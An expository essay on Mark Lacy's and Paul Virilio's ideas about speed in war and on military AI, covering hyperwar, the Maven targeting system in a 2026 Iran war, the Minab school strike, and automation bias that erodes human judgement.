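# Mark Lacy on Speed, AI and Human Control in War

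## Mark Lacy and Paul Virilio's theory of speed

Mark Lacy is a scholar of war and international politics who studies what happens when war moves faster than the people in charge can think. He is a Senior Lecturer at Lancaster University in England and, according to the university's *Dr Mark Lacy* page, researches how war is changing amid rapid changes in geopolitics, technology and the climate. In *Security and Climate Change* (2005), he criticised realism, the theory that world politics is a contest for security between self-interested states, and argued that it narrows how people think about security without providing it. He turned to the French theorist Paul Virilio in *Security, Technology and Global Politics* (2014), subtitled *Thinking with Virilio*. *Theorising Future Conflict* (2023) extends his interest in speed to the wars of the next 25 years, including the role of AI. Lacy also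 writes about military design, a movement that applies methods from design and the arts to military planning, and belongs to a group that studies generative AI in military organisations with funding from Canada's Department of National Defence.

Virilio came to study war through buildings and roads. In *Paul Virilio (1932–2018)*, an essay published by Verso two days after Virilio's death, Lacy (2018) traced this work back to a childhood under German occupation. A German patrol shot a girl from Virilio's neighbourhood, and the war left him feeling that the world was impermanent, like a film set. After the liberation he found the bunkers of the Atlantic Wall near Saint-Nazaire. He later told the theorist John Armitage that he realised from them that the German army had reorganised a whole continent into a single fortified city. From then on he studied transport and supply. He worked in stained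 glass, built a bunker-shaped church at Nevers with the architect Claude Parent, and taught architecture in Paris after the student revolt of 1968.

Virilio called his subject dromology, from the Greek *dromos*, a race course. It is the study of how speed shapes war, politics and society, and it covers slowing down as well as speeding up. A city wall, for example, slows an attacker, and a law slows conduct that the community thinks harmful. As Armitage explained in *Beyond Postmodernism?*, Virilio wanted an economics of speed alongside the economics of wealth, not in place of it. Marx had attributed the end of feudalism to economic change, but Virilio attributed it to weapons that armies could move quickly enough to make the fortified town useless.

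### Speed and nuclear warning time

Lacy's essay begins with city streets, which police want to cross quickly and revolutionaries want to block. Virilio read the wide boulevards of nineteenth-century Paris as a security measure because they were hard to barricade. The same ability to move quickly, extended across whole countries, made industrial war possible because states could send ever more people and equipment across ever larger territories. Armies then wanted machines that moved faster than any soldier, and Lacy treats nuclear weapons as the culmination of this obsession with speed.

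Technologies for seeing developed alongside technologies for moving. Lacy follows Virilio in tracing the development of seeing from the castle turret to the streetlight, the security camera and the drone, and then to software that searches large stores of data for patterns of behaviour. Each extends what the police or the army can watch.

Virilio's *Speed and Politics* (1977) uses an example from the British general J. F. C. Fuller to explain how fast weapons damage politics. Soldiers could see a javelin coming and raise a shield, but they could not parry a bullet, so they took cover in trenches or stayed out of range. Long-range missiles remove the protection of distance. Virilio wrote that in the early 1940s Paris was six days' walk from the border, three hours by car and one hour by plane, but that by 1977 it was a few minutes from anywhere. Defenders who cannot rely on distance have only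 decision time left, the time between learning of a threat or target and having to act on it.

Virilio's example is nuclear warning time. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, by his figures, the two superpowers had fifteen minutes' warning. Soviet rockets in Cuba threatened to cut the American warning to thirty seconds, which President Kennedy refused to accept, whatever the risk. The two governments afterwards set up the "hot line", a direct link between their leaders. By 1972, when Nixon and Brezhnev signed the first agreement to limit strategic arms, normal warning had fallen to ten minutes for ballistic missiles and two for satellite weapons. Virilio thought the agreement had less to do with counting weapons than with keeping a human being in the decision. If warning fell below one minute, a head of state would have no time to reflect. Defence would have to run automatically, and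 the decision to fight would pass to a few computer programs, with war moving at machine tempo, a pace set by computers at which people cannot weigh each decision.

Virilio gives no source for these numbers, and some are hard to take literally. No missile could fly from Cuba to Washington in thirty seconds, so that figure can at best mean the time left after someone noticed the launch. The general trend is easier to accept than the exact numbers. The Cuban case also fits the theory less well than Virilio seems to have thought. American warning time was about to shrink because the Soviet leadership had made a political choice to move rockets closer, not because the rockets had become faster.

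Still, the mechanism he describes does not depend on the exact number of minutes. A surprise attack at supersonic speed leaves so little time to detect, identify and respond that a leader would have to let the lowest level of the defence system fire interceptors on its own authority. Virilio wrote that the superpowers avoided this by negotiating away their anti-missile defences. They could not do the same with offensive weapons, because deterrence works only while the threat stays credible. Each side keeps its threat credible by making its missiles faster and longer-ranged, which again shortens the other side's warning.

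A 1967 incident, which Virilio took from the writer Harvey Wheeler, shows how much a few minutes can matter. During the Six-Day War, Israeli forces attacked the *Liberty*, an American reconnaissance ship, and an American carrier in the area responded. Soviet officers watching the radar could have mistaken the aircraft's change of course for the start of an attack. Washington explained over the hot line, and Moscow was satisfied. Virilio feared that a later crisis would leave no time for such a call, and that linked computer systems would replace the two leaders on the telephone.

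Virilio quoted Andrew Stratton's observation that automation moves human error from the moment of action to the moment of design rather than abolishing it. Stratton noted that an automatic system may already land a plane with less chance of an accident than a pilot. He wondered whether automatic control of nuclear weapons might one day be safer than human decision too, but warned that getting there could leave people little or no time to intervene. A state might therefore have fewer errors overall but nobody able to catch one that a designer had built in years earlier.

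### The integral accident

Virilio drew his best-known idea from this, that each technology brings its own accident. The Philosophical Salon's *Pure Jet Lag* (2018) quotes the standard version, in which the inventor of the ship also invents the shipwreck and the inventor of the plane also invents the plane crash. Virilio wanted science museums to put a hall of accidents next to each hall of machines, so that visitors and engineers would study failure as a product of the technology rather than as bad luck.

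Fast air defence also brings its own accidents. In *Communicating Threat in an Era of Speed and Fetishised Technology*, Allen (2020) recalled one from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which she covered as a journalist embedded at a Kuwaiti airbase. An American Patriot system, built to react quickly to incoming missiles, mistook a British Tornado jet for a missile and shot it down, killing both crew members. Allen had eaten breakfast with them that morning. She wrote that no one had time to intervene.

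Unlike these accidents, which each happen in one place, what Virilio called the integral accident spreads through connected systems and reaches everyone on the network more or less at once. In *The Kosovo War Took Place In Orbital Space*, an interview with Armitage about the 1999 war, Virilio contrasted the atomic bomb, which causes a specific accident in a specific place, with the "information bomb" of linked computers, which causes a global one. He compared this global accident to what stock-market traders call systemic risk, the danger that one failure brings down the whole system.

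The concrete examples come from finance. Armitage cites the stock market crash of 1987, which he attributes to the failure of automated trading programs. Virilio himself blamed such programs for the Asian financial crisis of the late 1990s, though in the interview he only asserts this. *Accidentology*, a critical article on Virilio's economics of speed, treats the "Flash Crash" of 6 May 2010 as an early sign of the integral accident. It credits him with drawing attention to the dangers of hyperconnected societies but faults him for preferring suggestion to empirical detail. That criticism and credit both seem fair. The full integral accident is still a forecast, because the financial cases show trouble spreading through connected systems but none of them struck everyone at the same moment, and Virilio himself called the Asian crisis only a prelude.

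Lacy applies the idea beyond finance. His Verso essay describes a possible future of cascading accidents, from climate change to permanent underemployment, for which the financial crisis and the war on terror were "just the trailer". He adds that a politics already swamped by contradictory information may be unwilling or unable to cope with them.

### Fatalism, determinism and Lacy's reply

Virilio's theory that every invention carries its own disaster has drawn the complaint that it leaves people nothing to do. Parent, his former partner, called him "Mr Catastrophe". The critical theorist Douglas Kellner made the fullest academic version of the complaint in *Virilio, War, and Technology*. He admired Virilio's writing on war but called his view of technology one-sided and technophobic. Kellner thought Virilio had built a model to fit weapons and then applied it to everything else, including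 the personal computer and the internet. Kellner saw these as contested ground, where states and corporations struggle for control and where people shut out of the old mass media might gain a voice. Virilio wrote hardly anything in his books about who might resist or redirect a technology, and not much about the firms that profit from it. Kellner called the result "military-technological determinism", in which weapons develop and society follows.

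Allen describes the same feature in terms of strategy. The Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz held that war continues politics by other means, so governments fight for their own purposes. On Allen's reading, Virilio thinks that technology drives conflict and that agency belongs to speed, not to the people who try to tame it. She finds his image of a runaway vehicle with failed brakes useful, but she wants people to keep control over how they use fast technologies, which assumes, contrary to his view, that they can.

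Lacy's 2014 book answers the charge of fatalism by disputing the apocalyptic reading of Virilio, and ends with a chapter called "Virilio's Negativity". Lacy concedes that Virilio offers no easy solutions, and locates the political force of the work in the questions Virilio leaves about speed and security. In the Verso essay, he writes that politicians, technologists and officials are liable to "magical thinking", the belief that a new technology will settle an economic or military problem without serious drawbacks, and that Virilio wrote to counter it. Lacy also points to Virilio's activism for the homeless in Paris and his conviction, held since the 1960s, that people can and must build something different.

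Virilio's statements support this reading. He told Armitage that his view of technology was "catastrophic, not catastrophist", and that resistance is always possible. Armitage, reviewing *The Information Bomb* in New Left Review, found the evidence "capricious" and the outlook deeply pessimistic, but the politics "not defeatist". Even Kellner conceded that someone had to counter the cheerleading of the 1990s. Kellner's hopes for the internet have held up less well than Virilio's warning, which Lacy quotes, that disinformation would work by flooding viewers with contradictory data.

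The charge of determinism is harder to answer, because a writer can warn of a danger for good reasons and still be wrong about its cause. If speed drives events, breaking the spell of magical thinking will change very little, but if governments do, Virilio needed to say much more about them. Lacy's essay does not settle which is true. Virilio's *Speed and Politics* offers a better reply in its account of 1972, when two hostile governments saw their decision time running out and bargained to keep some of it. Virilio doubted that such bargains could end the race, because stopping it would take "an act of faith in the enemy".

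## Lacy's argument about AI and the pace of war

Lacy writes in the Verso essay that the arms race Virilio saw between missile-building states "now extends to a range of new technologies and sciences", including AI. His example is the Third Offset Strategy, which the Pentagon announced in 2014. In American planning, an offset is a technical lead that makes up for a rival's larger forces. Nuclear weapons provided that lead in the 1950s, and guided weapons and stealth aircraft provided it from the 1970s. Officials hoped that robots and machine learning would provide the next one.

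### How fear of rivals drives the race

Lacy reports that the planners believe new technologies are coming and that the United States may be unable to control their effects on society and war. They also reason that rival states or armed groups might get robotics, machine learning, biotechnology or cyberweapons first and use them against the United States, so it has to stay ahead. Lacy himself adds that "this race for technological supremacy is the logic that drives our societies", and that the search for better defence may change human life in ways nobody can predict.

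Doubt about whether they can control AI leads governments to speed up rather than slow down, because a technology that nobody can control looks even more dangerous in a rival's hands. This is a stronger argument than Lacy's complaint about magical thinking, which applies only to officials who overlook the drawbacks of a new weapon. Better information could correct those officials, but it will not slow down a government that already understands the danger and is afraid of coming second.

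Scholars of international relations call this kind of trap a security dilemma, in which what one state does to protect itself makes others feel less safe, and they respond in kind. Realists have relied on the idea for decades, so Lacy, who criticised realism in 2005, ends up close to a realist argument. This helps his case, because a reader who rejects Virilio's view that technology drives history can still accept that governments respond to one another out of fear.

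Lacy offers little evidence for the mechanism. He cites the military thinking of one country and gives no case of a state that fielded a weapon too early because it feared a rival. Later American policy does fit the pattern. Peace Policy (2026), a University of Notre Dame publication, reported that Secretary of War Pete Hegseth had announced a strategy in January to "accelerate America's military AI dominance" and build an "AI-first" force. American officials were still talking about a race more than a decade after the Third Offset. But such talk also helps officials win money for their programmes, and it is little evidence that anyone has lost control of a weapon.

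The race Lacy describes also unfolds over the years states take to acquire weapons, whereas Virilio's warning times give a leader facing a missile attack only minutes. The "accelerated pace of change" in Lancaster University's description of Lacy's research is mostly change over years. But if fear of a rival leads a state to spend fewer years testing and debating a system, more of the design errors that Stratton described will remain when it enters service, where operators may have only seconds to notice them. Lacy does not spell out this link in the essay, but it follows from reading his account of the race alongside Virilio's account of warning time, and it is the strongest case for worrying about AI and speed together.

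### *Theorising Future Conflict* and the machinic

In *Theorising Future Conflict*, which Routledge published online on 19 December 2023, Lacy expects all states, not only the United States, to run arms races in drones, robotics, AI and quantum computing. He expects these races to affect politics and the economy as well as war. He looks ahead to 2049, the year in which the film *Blade Runner 2049* is set. The US Department of Defense has suggested that China will be a world-shaping military power by then.

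Lacy groups the changes into three trends: the impure, the granular and the machinic. ACR-GNY (2024), a New York conflict-resolution association, listed them when it announced an online talk by him that April. The impure trend is conflict that blurs war and peace, above all sub-threshold conflict, meaning hostile acts such as sabotage or hacking that fall short of starting a war. The granular trend is the changing scale of conflict, including war in cities. The machinic trend is the move towards robots, automation and AI.

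Two chapters deal with the machinic. Lacy calls the first "The Battle Angels of Our Better Nature". The title apparently combines *The Better Angels of Our Nature*, in which Steven Pinker argued that violence has declined over the centuries, with *Battle Angel*, a Japanese comic about a cyborg fighter. The pun raises the question of whether fighting machines could make war less cruel. Robots don't panic or want revenge, but a government that risks fewer of its own soldiers may find it easier to start a war.

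The next chapter is "The Great Accelerator? AI and the Future of Warfare". AI could accelerate the fighting itself, the development of new weapons, or the book's other two trends. Lacy's later writing most supports the third possibility. He expects AI to help small groups carry out attacks that once required a state, which would strengthen the trend he calls the impure, and to help governments learn more from the data they collect on their populations. On this reading, AI matters more for speeding up existing changes than as a new kind of weapon.

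The question mark is weak evidence of caution. Lacy also puts one in the titles of his chapters on liberal warfare and "cyberpunk" international politics, so it may be a habit of style. His conclusion is better evidence. He expects familiar problems from international relations and the history of war to keep shaping future warfare, though in unprecedented political and technological settings. If so, AI would leave less time for old dangers such as rivalry and misjudgement to subside. This is a more modest claim than that machines will take over war, and it is easier to defend.

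Lacy has also moved some way from Virilio's bleakness. In 2018 he named *Blade Runner 2049* as the kind of future Virilio's work pointed towards. Five years later he thought the real 2049 was unlikely to look like that film, but he rejected the hope that a "civilising process" would remove violence from human life.

### What "control" means in the 2024 article

Lacy's fullest open statement of his views on the future is *The future of control/The control of the future* (Lacy, 2024), an article for the fiftieth anniversary of the *Review of International Studies* that looks ahead to 2074. Lacy uses "control" mostly to mean a state's control of its own society through surveillance and policing. He takes the idea from the philosopher Gilles Deleuze, who saw in the 1980s that sensors and computers could make surveillance constant. Lacy does not discuss how an officer keeps command of an autonomous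 weapon, or describe hyperwar, in which AI runs so much of the cycle of sensing, deciding and acting that human decisions nearly disappear.

Lacy asks what the wars in Gaza or Ukraine would look like after another fifty years of technological and political change, and says that "technological acceleration" makes this so hard to answer. In this passage, speed makes it harder for governments to foresee which weapons are coming, and therefore to plan or write rules for them.

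The problem grows if more people can make such weapons. Lacy cites the security scholar Audrey Kurth Cronin, who argues that new weapons used to require a state's money and expertise, but individuals and small groups can now combine drones, robots and AI in ways that will surprise governments. Kurth Cronin thinks better defences and regulation can manage the danger. Lacy is less sure that states can keep control. If Kurth Cronin is right about who can build weapons, this race will also be harder to stop than the missile race. Nixon and Brezhnev could make a deal because their governments owned the missiles, but governments cannot make one on behalf of everyone who builds weapons at home.

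But Lacy also writes that technological change may speed up at some times and slow down at others, that people may refuse some inventions, and that states may outlaw those that prove too disruptive. This view differs from the determinism that Kellner found in Virilio. It is also hard to reconcile with Lacy's own account of the arms race, because if each state fears that its rivals will get a technology first, each has a reason to keep that technology legal for its own forces. Lacy does not explain when the wish to ban a weapon would outweigh the fear of lacking it, and his argument needs that explanation if it is to guide anyone.

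### Accidental war and the case for a quieter future

Lacy gives his clearest warning about accidental war in the same article, where he writes that "a series of accidents and miscalculations" could leave the survivors of a catastrophic war in a wasteland like the one in the *Mad Max* films. The warning also applies to states that trust nuclear deterrence to protect them. They may be ignoring the chance that an opponent will "escalate to de-escalate", which means using more violence, perhaps a limited nuclear strike, to frighten the other side into backing down.

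Lacy then sets this accidental war aside to discuss futures in which it does not happen. The passage shows that he takes accidental war seriously, but it does not support the claim that AI makes such a war more likely, because he does not say that AI or speed would cause it. He is more specific about space, where an accident could damage the satellites that support both deterrence and ordinary military operations. Such an accident would be close to Virilio's integral accident, because many forces on the ground depend on the same satellites and could lose them at the same time.

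The article's more hopeful forecasts come from other writers. Mark Galeotti, who writes on security and coined the phrase "the weaponisation of everything", expects states to fight increasingly with disinformation, economic pressure and the law. He acknowledges that sanctions and false claims about vaccines also kill people, but he would rather face unpleasant memes than nuclear missiles. He also believes that direct war between states is becoming too expensive. On Lacy's reading, the novelist William Gibson imagines great powers that race to build new technologies and sometimes show them off as a warning, but stop short of open war.

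Lacy reports both views at length without adopting either. Galeotti writes of learning to love a "permanent, bloodless war", and Lacy answers that people trapped in Gaza or Ukraine might not find much to love. Galeotti's forecast challenges anyone who worries mainly about fast battles, because if states mostly avoid battle, AI will be used more for hacking, surveillance and propaganda. Yet a conflict stays below the threshold of open war only while both sides judge correctly where that threshold lies. Lacy notes that acts below that threshold are hard to trace and manage. A government that has to answer a cyberattack within minutes may have to guess who launched it.

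### Who decides what happens to other people's bodies

Near the end of the article, Lacy turns from the dangers of war to the power to wage it. He writes, "Questions of war are, at root, questions about bodies". He asks who gets to decide that some people will kill or die for a political purpose, and for what reasons. He draws on the philosopher Giorgio Agamben, who sees politics as resting on the power to decide whom to torture or when to send people to war. Lacy calls the question of who has the power to decide what happens to other people's bodies the most "timeless" in his field.

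This question adds a moral concern to the argument about speed, beyond the concern about an arms race. Suppose an automatic system works exactly as its designers intended and kills an enemy soldier whom the laws of war allowed it to attack. The death was not an accident, but it is still fair to ask who decided on it. The officer on duty had no time to consider the case, and the designers had never heard of the soldier. When machines act this fast, many people's choices can lead to a death that none of them chose.

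A defender of such systems could reply that a commander makes the decision when switching the system on, just as a commander who lays a minefield does not choose each victim. This is a reasonable reply for a ship's defences, because almost anything that approaches a ship at the speed of a missile is a missile. It is much weaker for a system that searches a city for weeks, because the commander cannot know in advance whom it will find.

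Lacy goes on to ask what will happen to politics if technology changes the human body so much by 2074 that pain and injury no longer mean what they do now. His question about who decides applies more directly to a targeting system than to his cyborgs, but he does not apply it that way himself.

### Why Lacy refuses to predict

Lacy called the introduction to his 2023 book "A Mug's Game", British slang for something only a fool would expect to win. In the 2024 article he again calls it risky to predict particular events or technologies, and offers a "sketch" of likely problems instead. He also uses science fiction. Following the novelist Kim Stanley Robinson, he treats it as a way of "modelling" possible futures that academics may be reluctant to discuss, though he does not think novelists can foresee more than governments or businesses can.

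Lacy made a similar case in a chapter for the *Routledge Handbook of the Future of Warfare*. In a review of the handbook, Raymond Steenkamp Fonseca (2024) wrote that Lacy and the historian Beatrice Heuser warned against precise prediction and saw limits in standard tools such as scenario planning. Steenkamp Fonseca added that rapid change makes strategic thinking more necessary but its results less certain.

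Other contributors to the handbook doubt that military change is as fast as it looks. According to Steenkamp Fonseca, Heuser and two co-authors argue that armed forces normally evolve gradually because they need years to buy a technology, test it, train with it and fit it into their doctrine. Christopher Coker warns against exaggerating the pace of change and recalls "Superiority", a 1951 story by Arthur C. Clarke. In the story, the most advanced power loses a war because it keeps introducing new weapons before they work properly, while its enemy keeps building older weapons that work.

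This objection weakens the claim that every state must race. Governments may announce far more than they field, and those that hurry may end up weaker. Lacy could answer that hasty deployment is what he fears, and that Clarke's losing side is an example of it. But Clarke's story also suggests a way out of the race that Lacy's account omits. A state that expects untested weapons to fail has a selfish reason to slow down, even if it doesn't trust its enemy.

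Refusing to predict also has a drawback. A writer who allows for both acceleration and slowdown, and for both tighter state control and its collapse, will rarely be wrong, but offers little help to a defence ministry that has to decide whether a system may fire without human approval. Lacy even suggests that writing about the future ought to leave readers feeling overwhelmed. His account of the arms race is more useful because it can be tested. If it is right, governments will cut testing and human review when they believe a rival is ahead, and restore them when the fear passes.

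Lacy keeps to the same approach in *Future Warfare*, a textbook he has written with other specialists, due on 11 January 2027. It will cover AI alongside subjects such as drones, quantum technology and war in space. Each chapter will include scenarios for students to think through, and the book will end with a project in which readers design a wargame. In an endorsement, Perry Bishop, a British Army colonel, recommends the book as a way to understand future conflict rather than predict it.

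## Whether AI speeds up war and crowds out judgement

Lacy fears a military AI race driven by governments' distrust of their rivals. Some soldiers welcome faster war because they expect the faster side to win. John Allen, a retired US Marine general, and the AI entrepreneur Amir Husain made this case in an essay for the U.S. Naval Institute (2017). Anthony King, a British professor of war studies, doubts that AI makes war faster at all. The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 is a large test of both views. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, predicted in Small Wars Journal's *The First AI-Driven War?* (2026) that people would remember the war as the first big combat operation that AI really drove.

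### Hyperwar and the OODA loop

Allen and Husain build on the OODA loop, a model of combat developed by the American fighter pilot John Boyd. A pilot observes the enemy, orients (works out what the observations mean), decides what to do and acts, then starts again by observing the result. If one pilot completes the loop faster, the other keeps responding to a situation that has already changed.

Allen and Husain define hyperwar as conflict in which human decision-making is "almost entirely absent" from this loop. People give broad instructions, and machines plan the mission, carry it out and make thousands of smaller decisions without further human input. Lacy does not use the term in the Verso essay, so it is best kept for their idea.

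They expect machines to win because people think slowly, get tired and can attend to only a few things at once. An army can train only so many good officers, but it can copy good software as often as it likes. With that software, it could instantly coordinate a large group of sensors and weapons, mass them where the enemy cannot bring up reinforcements in time, and scatter them again. A small force that kept doing this could beat a much larger one, because it would need to be stronger only where and when it attacked.

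Two fictional battles illustrate the argument. In the first, set in January 2018, hackers blind an American destroyer before a swarm of drones arrives. The crew has seconds to make each decision and loses the ship. In the second, set in May 2027, the ship's AI defeats the hackers within microseconds, infers that a physical attack will follow and calls the crew to battle stations. The captain releases a defensive swarm with a sweep of the hand, and the ship survives. Afterwards, the captain reflects that nearly every step requiring a human decision put the ship at risk.

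The stories are persuasive about ships, where a crew facing supersonic weapons has no time to confer. But Allen and Husain chose a case in which nobody could doubt that the attack was real. A system that orients wrongly will carry out its mistake just as fast, as the Patriot battery did in 2003 when it shot down a British jet. For this reason, James Johnson, who studies AI and strategy, goes back to Boyd and stresses that he cared most about orientation, which draws on perception, emotion and rules of thumb. Johnson doubts that software can replace these in a new and uncertain situation. By 2021 Allen and Husain were themselves calling for "safer, more explainable AI systems" in *AI Will Change War*.

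### Why AI might make war slower

King thinks both enthusiasts and alarmists have misunderstood what armies use AI for. In *AI At War* (2023), he described AI as a new form of military intelligence, a way to see "the other side of the hill". Algorithms can sort more data than any headquarters could read, but commanders still have to balance political and military aims with incomplete information. King pointed out that even the managers of Google and Amazon, the leading data companies, do not expect an algorithm to make their strategic decisions.

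Part of this argument is out of date. King wrote that AI recognises neither causes nor intentions. But in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, a former technology chief of the Pentagon's Maven project says that language models can now help analysts interpret what an enemy intends and work out possible responses. King's view of command does not depend on AI having these limits, because someone still has to judge the political effects of a strike, negotiate with diplomats and persuade superiors, however good the software becomes.

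King's 2025 book, *AI, Automation, and War*, claims, more surprisingly, that AI can slow the fighting down. StrategyPage's *Book Review* sets out the reasoning. In Ukraine, drones and sensors watch the front so closely that even a small group of soldiers draws accurate fire when it moves. An army has to destroy the enemy's surveillance before it can advance, which takes a long exchange of fire. The front may therefore hardly move for months, even though a gun may fire sooner after someone spots a target. The battle for Bakhmut, for example, lasted from July 2022 to May 2023 and resembled Verdun more than a blitzkrieg.

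King may overstate AI's role in the stalemate at Bakhmut. Cheap drones with human pilots and a lot of artillery might have produced the same result, and one battle is not enough evidence to separate the causes. But Bakhmut does show the weaker point that quick targeting does not necessarily lead to a quick war.

Lawrence Freedman, a historian of strategy, helps to reconcile the two positions. In *Does Artificial Intelligence Change the Nature of War?* (2023), he traced many scare stories about AI to the aspects of war "in which time is of the essence" and advanced weapons face each other. Those aspects include the defence of Allen and Husain's destroyer, but not holding a city or choosing war aims. A navy may therefore need automatic defences for its ships while its government gains nothing by choosing its war aims faster.

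Freedman's distinction is harder to apply to choosing targets, because a mobile missile launcher may drive off within minutes but a building won't move.

### A thousand targets in a day

Palantir, a data company, supplies the Pentagon with the Maven Smart System. Maven is a decision-support system, meaning software that sorts data and proposes targets or actions for a person to approve. According to CSIS, it combines drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and documents on one map. Image-recognition models draw a yellow box around anything that may be a target. A person checks the label, compares the aircraft or missiles that could hit the target, orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen. Staff used to move this information by hand between eight or nine systems.

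According to CSIS, Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, ten times as many as they could manage before they had it. That averages one target about every 86 seconds. This is the gap between strikes, not the time officers spent deciding on each one, because work on many targets can go on at once.

The time available for each target is the gap multiplied by the number of targets that staff were working on at once. Ten teams working in parallel would have had about 14 minutes per target, and a hundred teams about 2.4 hours, but the Pentagon has not said how many teams there were. Planners could also have done much of the work before the war. Al-Monitor (2026), citing CSIS, reported that the campaign settled after three weeks at 300 to 500 targets a day, or one every three to five minutes. That slowdown is consistent with planners starting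 with a stock of prepared targets, but also with a shortage of things left to hit.

Staff numbers are a better guide to judgement than the 86 seconds. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an American corps using Maven needed about 20 people to match a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than 2,000. If each cell hypothetically had to handle 1,000 targets in a day, with everyone working round the clock, the 2,000 people could give each target 48 hours of staff time and the 20 could give it about 29 minutes.

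Supporters of Maven can fairly reply that most of those 48 hours involved no judgement. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Maven, says that analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time collecting data and only 3 per cent analysing it. If so, the 48 hours contained about 86 minutes of analysis, and software that did all the collecting could make targeting some thirty times faster without reducing the time for analysis. Even so, the 20 people in the example would have only a third of the old time for analysis, because the cut in staff is larger than the saving in work.

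Whether faster software crowds out judgement depends on whether commanders use the time it saves to check targets or to find more of them. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, Steven Feldstein, a former American official, tells O'Connor (2026) that commanders mostly use such systems to generate as many targets as possible. He thinks leaders have confused speed and scale with victory.

The course of the war supports Feldstein. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets hit by American forces in 38 days. The first day's strikes killed Iran's supreme leader. Yet according to O'Connor, Iran was still attacking American forces and oil tankers nearly nine months later. John Arquilla, a scholar of military strategy, concluded in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* (2026) that strategic air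 power had failed again, even with AI.

This counts against Allen and Husain's forecast that a commander with faster systems would "consistently dominate". It is a weaker test of hyperwar itself, in which machines would fight machines with hardly any human decisions. King was right that fast targeting would not bring a fast victory, but the Iran campaign does not test his explanation. Soldiers in Bakhmut could not advance because drones were watching them, whereas the campaign in Iran relied on strikes from a distance.

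### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A United Nations mission reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), while Egypt Independent gives the Iranian state media's figure of 168 children and 14 adults.

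Most accounts begin with old intelligence. American forces believed the site was a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The Washington Post (2026) reported in March that an intelligence error on the target list was probably the cause. The New York Times (2026) noted that staff sometimes do not verify such information in the opening days of a war.

Later reports suggest that people had a chance to catch the error. Three sources told CNN that officials had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence for the sake of "expediency", even though the Pentagon's targeting software displayed alerts (reported in The New Arab, *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, 2026). According to The Decoder, the military also missed a note that identified the site as a school.

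The case against AI rests mainly on Bloomberg's account of an internal Pentagon review, which Erfan (2026) summarises in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*. Officials told Bloomberg that investigators had found over-reliance on AI, along with old intelligence, outdated satellite images and staffing cuts. Erfan's headline overstates these findings by naming only AI as a cause. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target.

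Others defend the software. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems had largely done what they were programmed to do in the war as a whole, and that the people using them may be unable to keep up. Sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* also blame people. Newer satellite images showed added walls and a separate entrance, but reviewers who had only the old information had little reason to doubt that the site was military. Rebecca Crootof, a legal scholar, holds the Pentagon responsible in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (2026). She cites a 2015 American strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan, which killed at least 42 people two years before the Maven project began.

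These explanations are compatible. An old record made the school look like a base, people who could have corrected it did not, and trust in the software may have made the missing check easier to overlook. The Afghan strike shows that such mistakes can happen without AI, but AI may still have made this one more likely.

Virilio's theory does not explain the hurry in this case. The leaders he describes have only minutes because missiles are already on their way, but the school was a fixed target, and the United States and Israel chose the day the war began. If officials skipped a check to save time, the pressure came from their own plan to hit a great many targets at once. Allen and Husain could defend that plan, because an enemy struck everywhere at once can hardly respond. But their argument only justifies firing quickly, and staff could have checked a fixed site weeks earlier.

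The Pentagon had not published its inquiry by late October, although Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, received the findings in April. An official told Egypt Independent that the delay came from a need to examine failures that went back years. In July, however, the Associated Press (2026) reported that the military had evidence almost immediately that the site of the school had been hit. Because the inquiry is unpublished, outsiders cannot tell who reviewed the target, how long they spent on it or what Maven displayed.

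Central Command has since tightened its procedures and now uses more AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). This is sensible, because public information already showed a school at the site, and an automatic comparison with public maps might have caught the error. But if CNN's sources are right, officials already had alerts and carried on, so another alert will help only if officials are required to stop when they get one.

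### How approval can become a formality

RTÉ reported that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, insists people will always make the final decision on what to shoot. David Petraeus, a retired American general, believes a person made that decision at Minab. Even if both are right, that person may have exercised very little judgement.

Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, explains how AI can speed up war and crowd out judgement in EISA's podcast interview *What is...the Role of Automation in War?* Maven suggests which targets to consider and gives the operator information that it has already processed. The suggestions keep coming, and the operator has to keep pace. Schwarz argues that this leaves little room to check the system's information or reject its advice, so software that only makes suggestions comes to work almost like an autonomous weapon.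 Approving a target also takes less effort than refusing one, because the operator can approve with a click but has to look beyond the screen for a reason to refuse.

Psychologists use the term automation bias for the tendency to trust a machine over one's own doubts. In *Robot Wars*, the opening chapter of the 2025 book, King reports Johnson's warning that this bias will be strongest in a crisis, when officers have too much data and do not know what to do. They may then defer to AI so much that it becomes, in effect, the commander. King is confident that a human will keep the final decision, but this is not very reassuring if that person has no independent view of the target.

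More accurate software could make people less careful. According to 2024 Pentagon data cited by Air Force Times, Maven identified about 60 per cent of objects correctly, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In bad weather its score fell below 30 per cent. An operator who sees four wrong labels in every ten has good reason to stay alert. If only one in a hundred were wrong, the operator might stop looking closely, yet a list of 13,000 targets would still contain 130 mistakes.

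Schwarz and Johnson give good reasons to expect officers to defer to military targeting software, but there are few measurements of how often they do. An experiment could give trained officers a list of targets that includes known errors, and show the machine's recommendations to only half the officers. If that half missed more errors than the other half, and the difference grew as the list got longer, speed would be crowding out judgement. It would also help to know what share of Maven's recommendations officers rejected in Iran, but the Pentagon declined to comment to Al-Monitor on the system's performance there.

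Evidence from earlier wars is indirect. In *Maven's dawn* (2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi examined the American military's early use of AI in Somalia. Civilian harm rose after the military introduced AI targeting, and Shabibi found no evidence that AI had reduced it. More strikes or different targets could also explain the rise, so the finding does not show that operators trusted the software too much.

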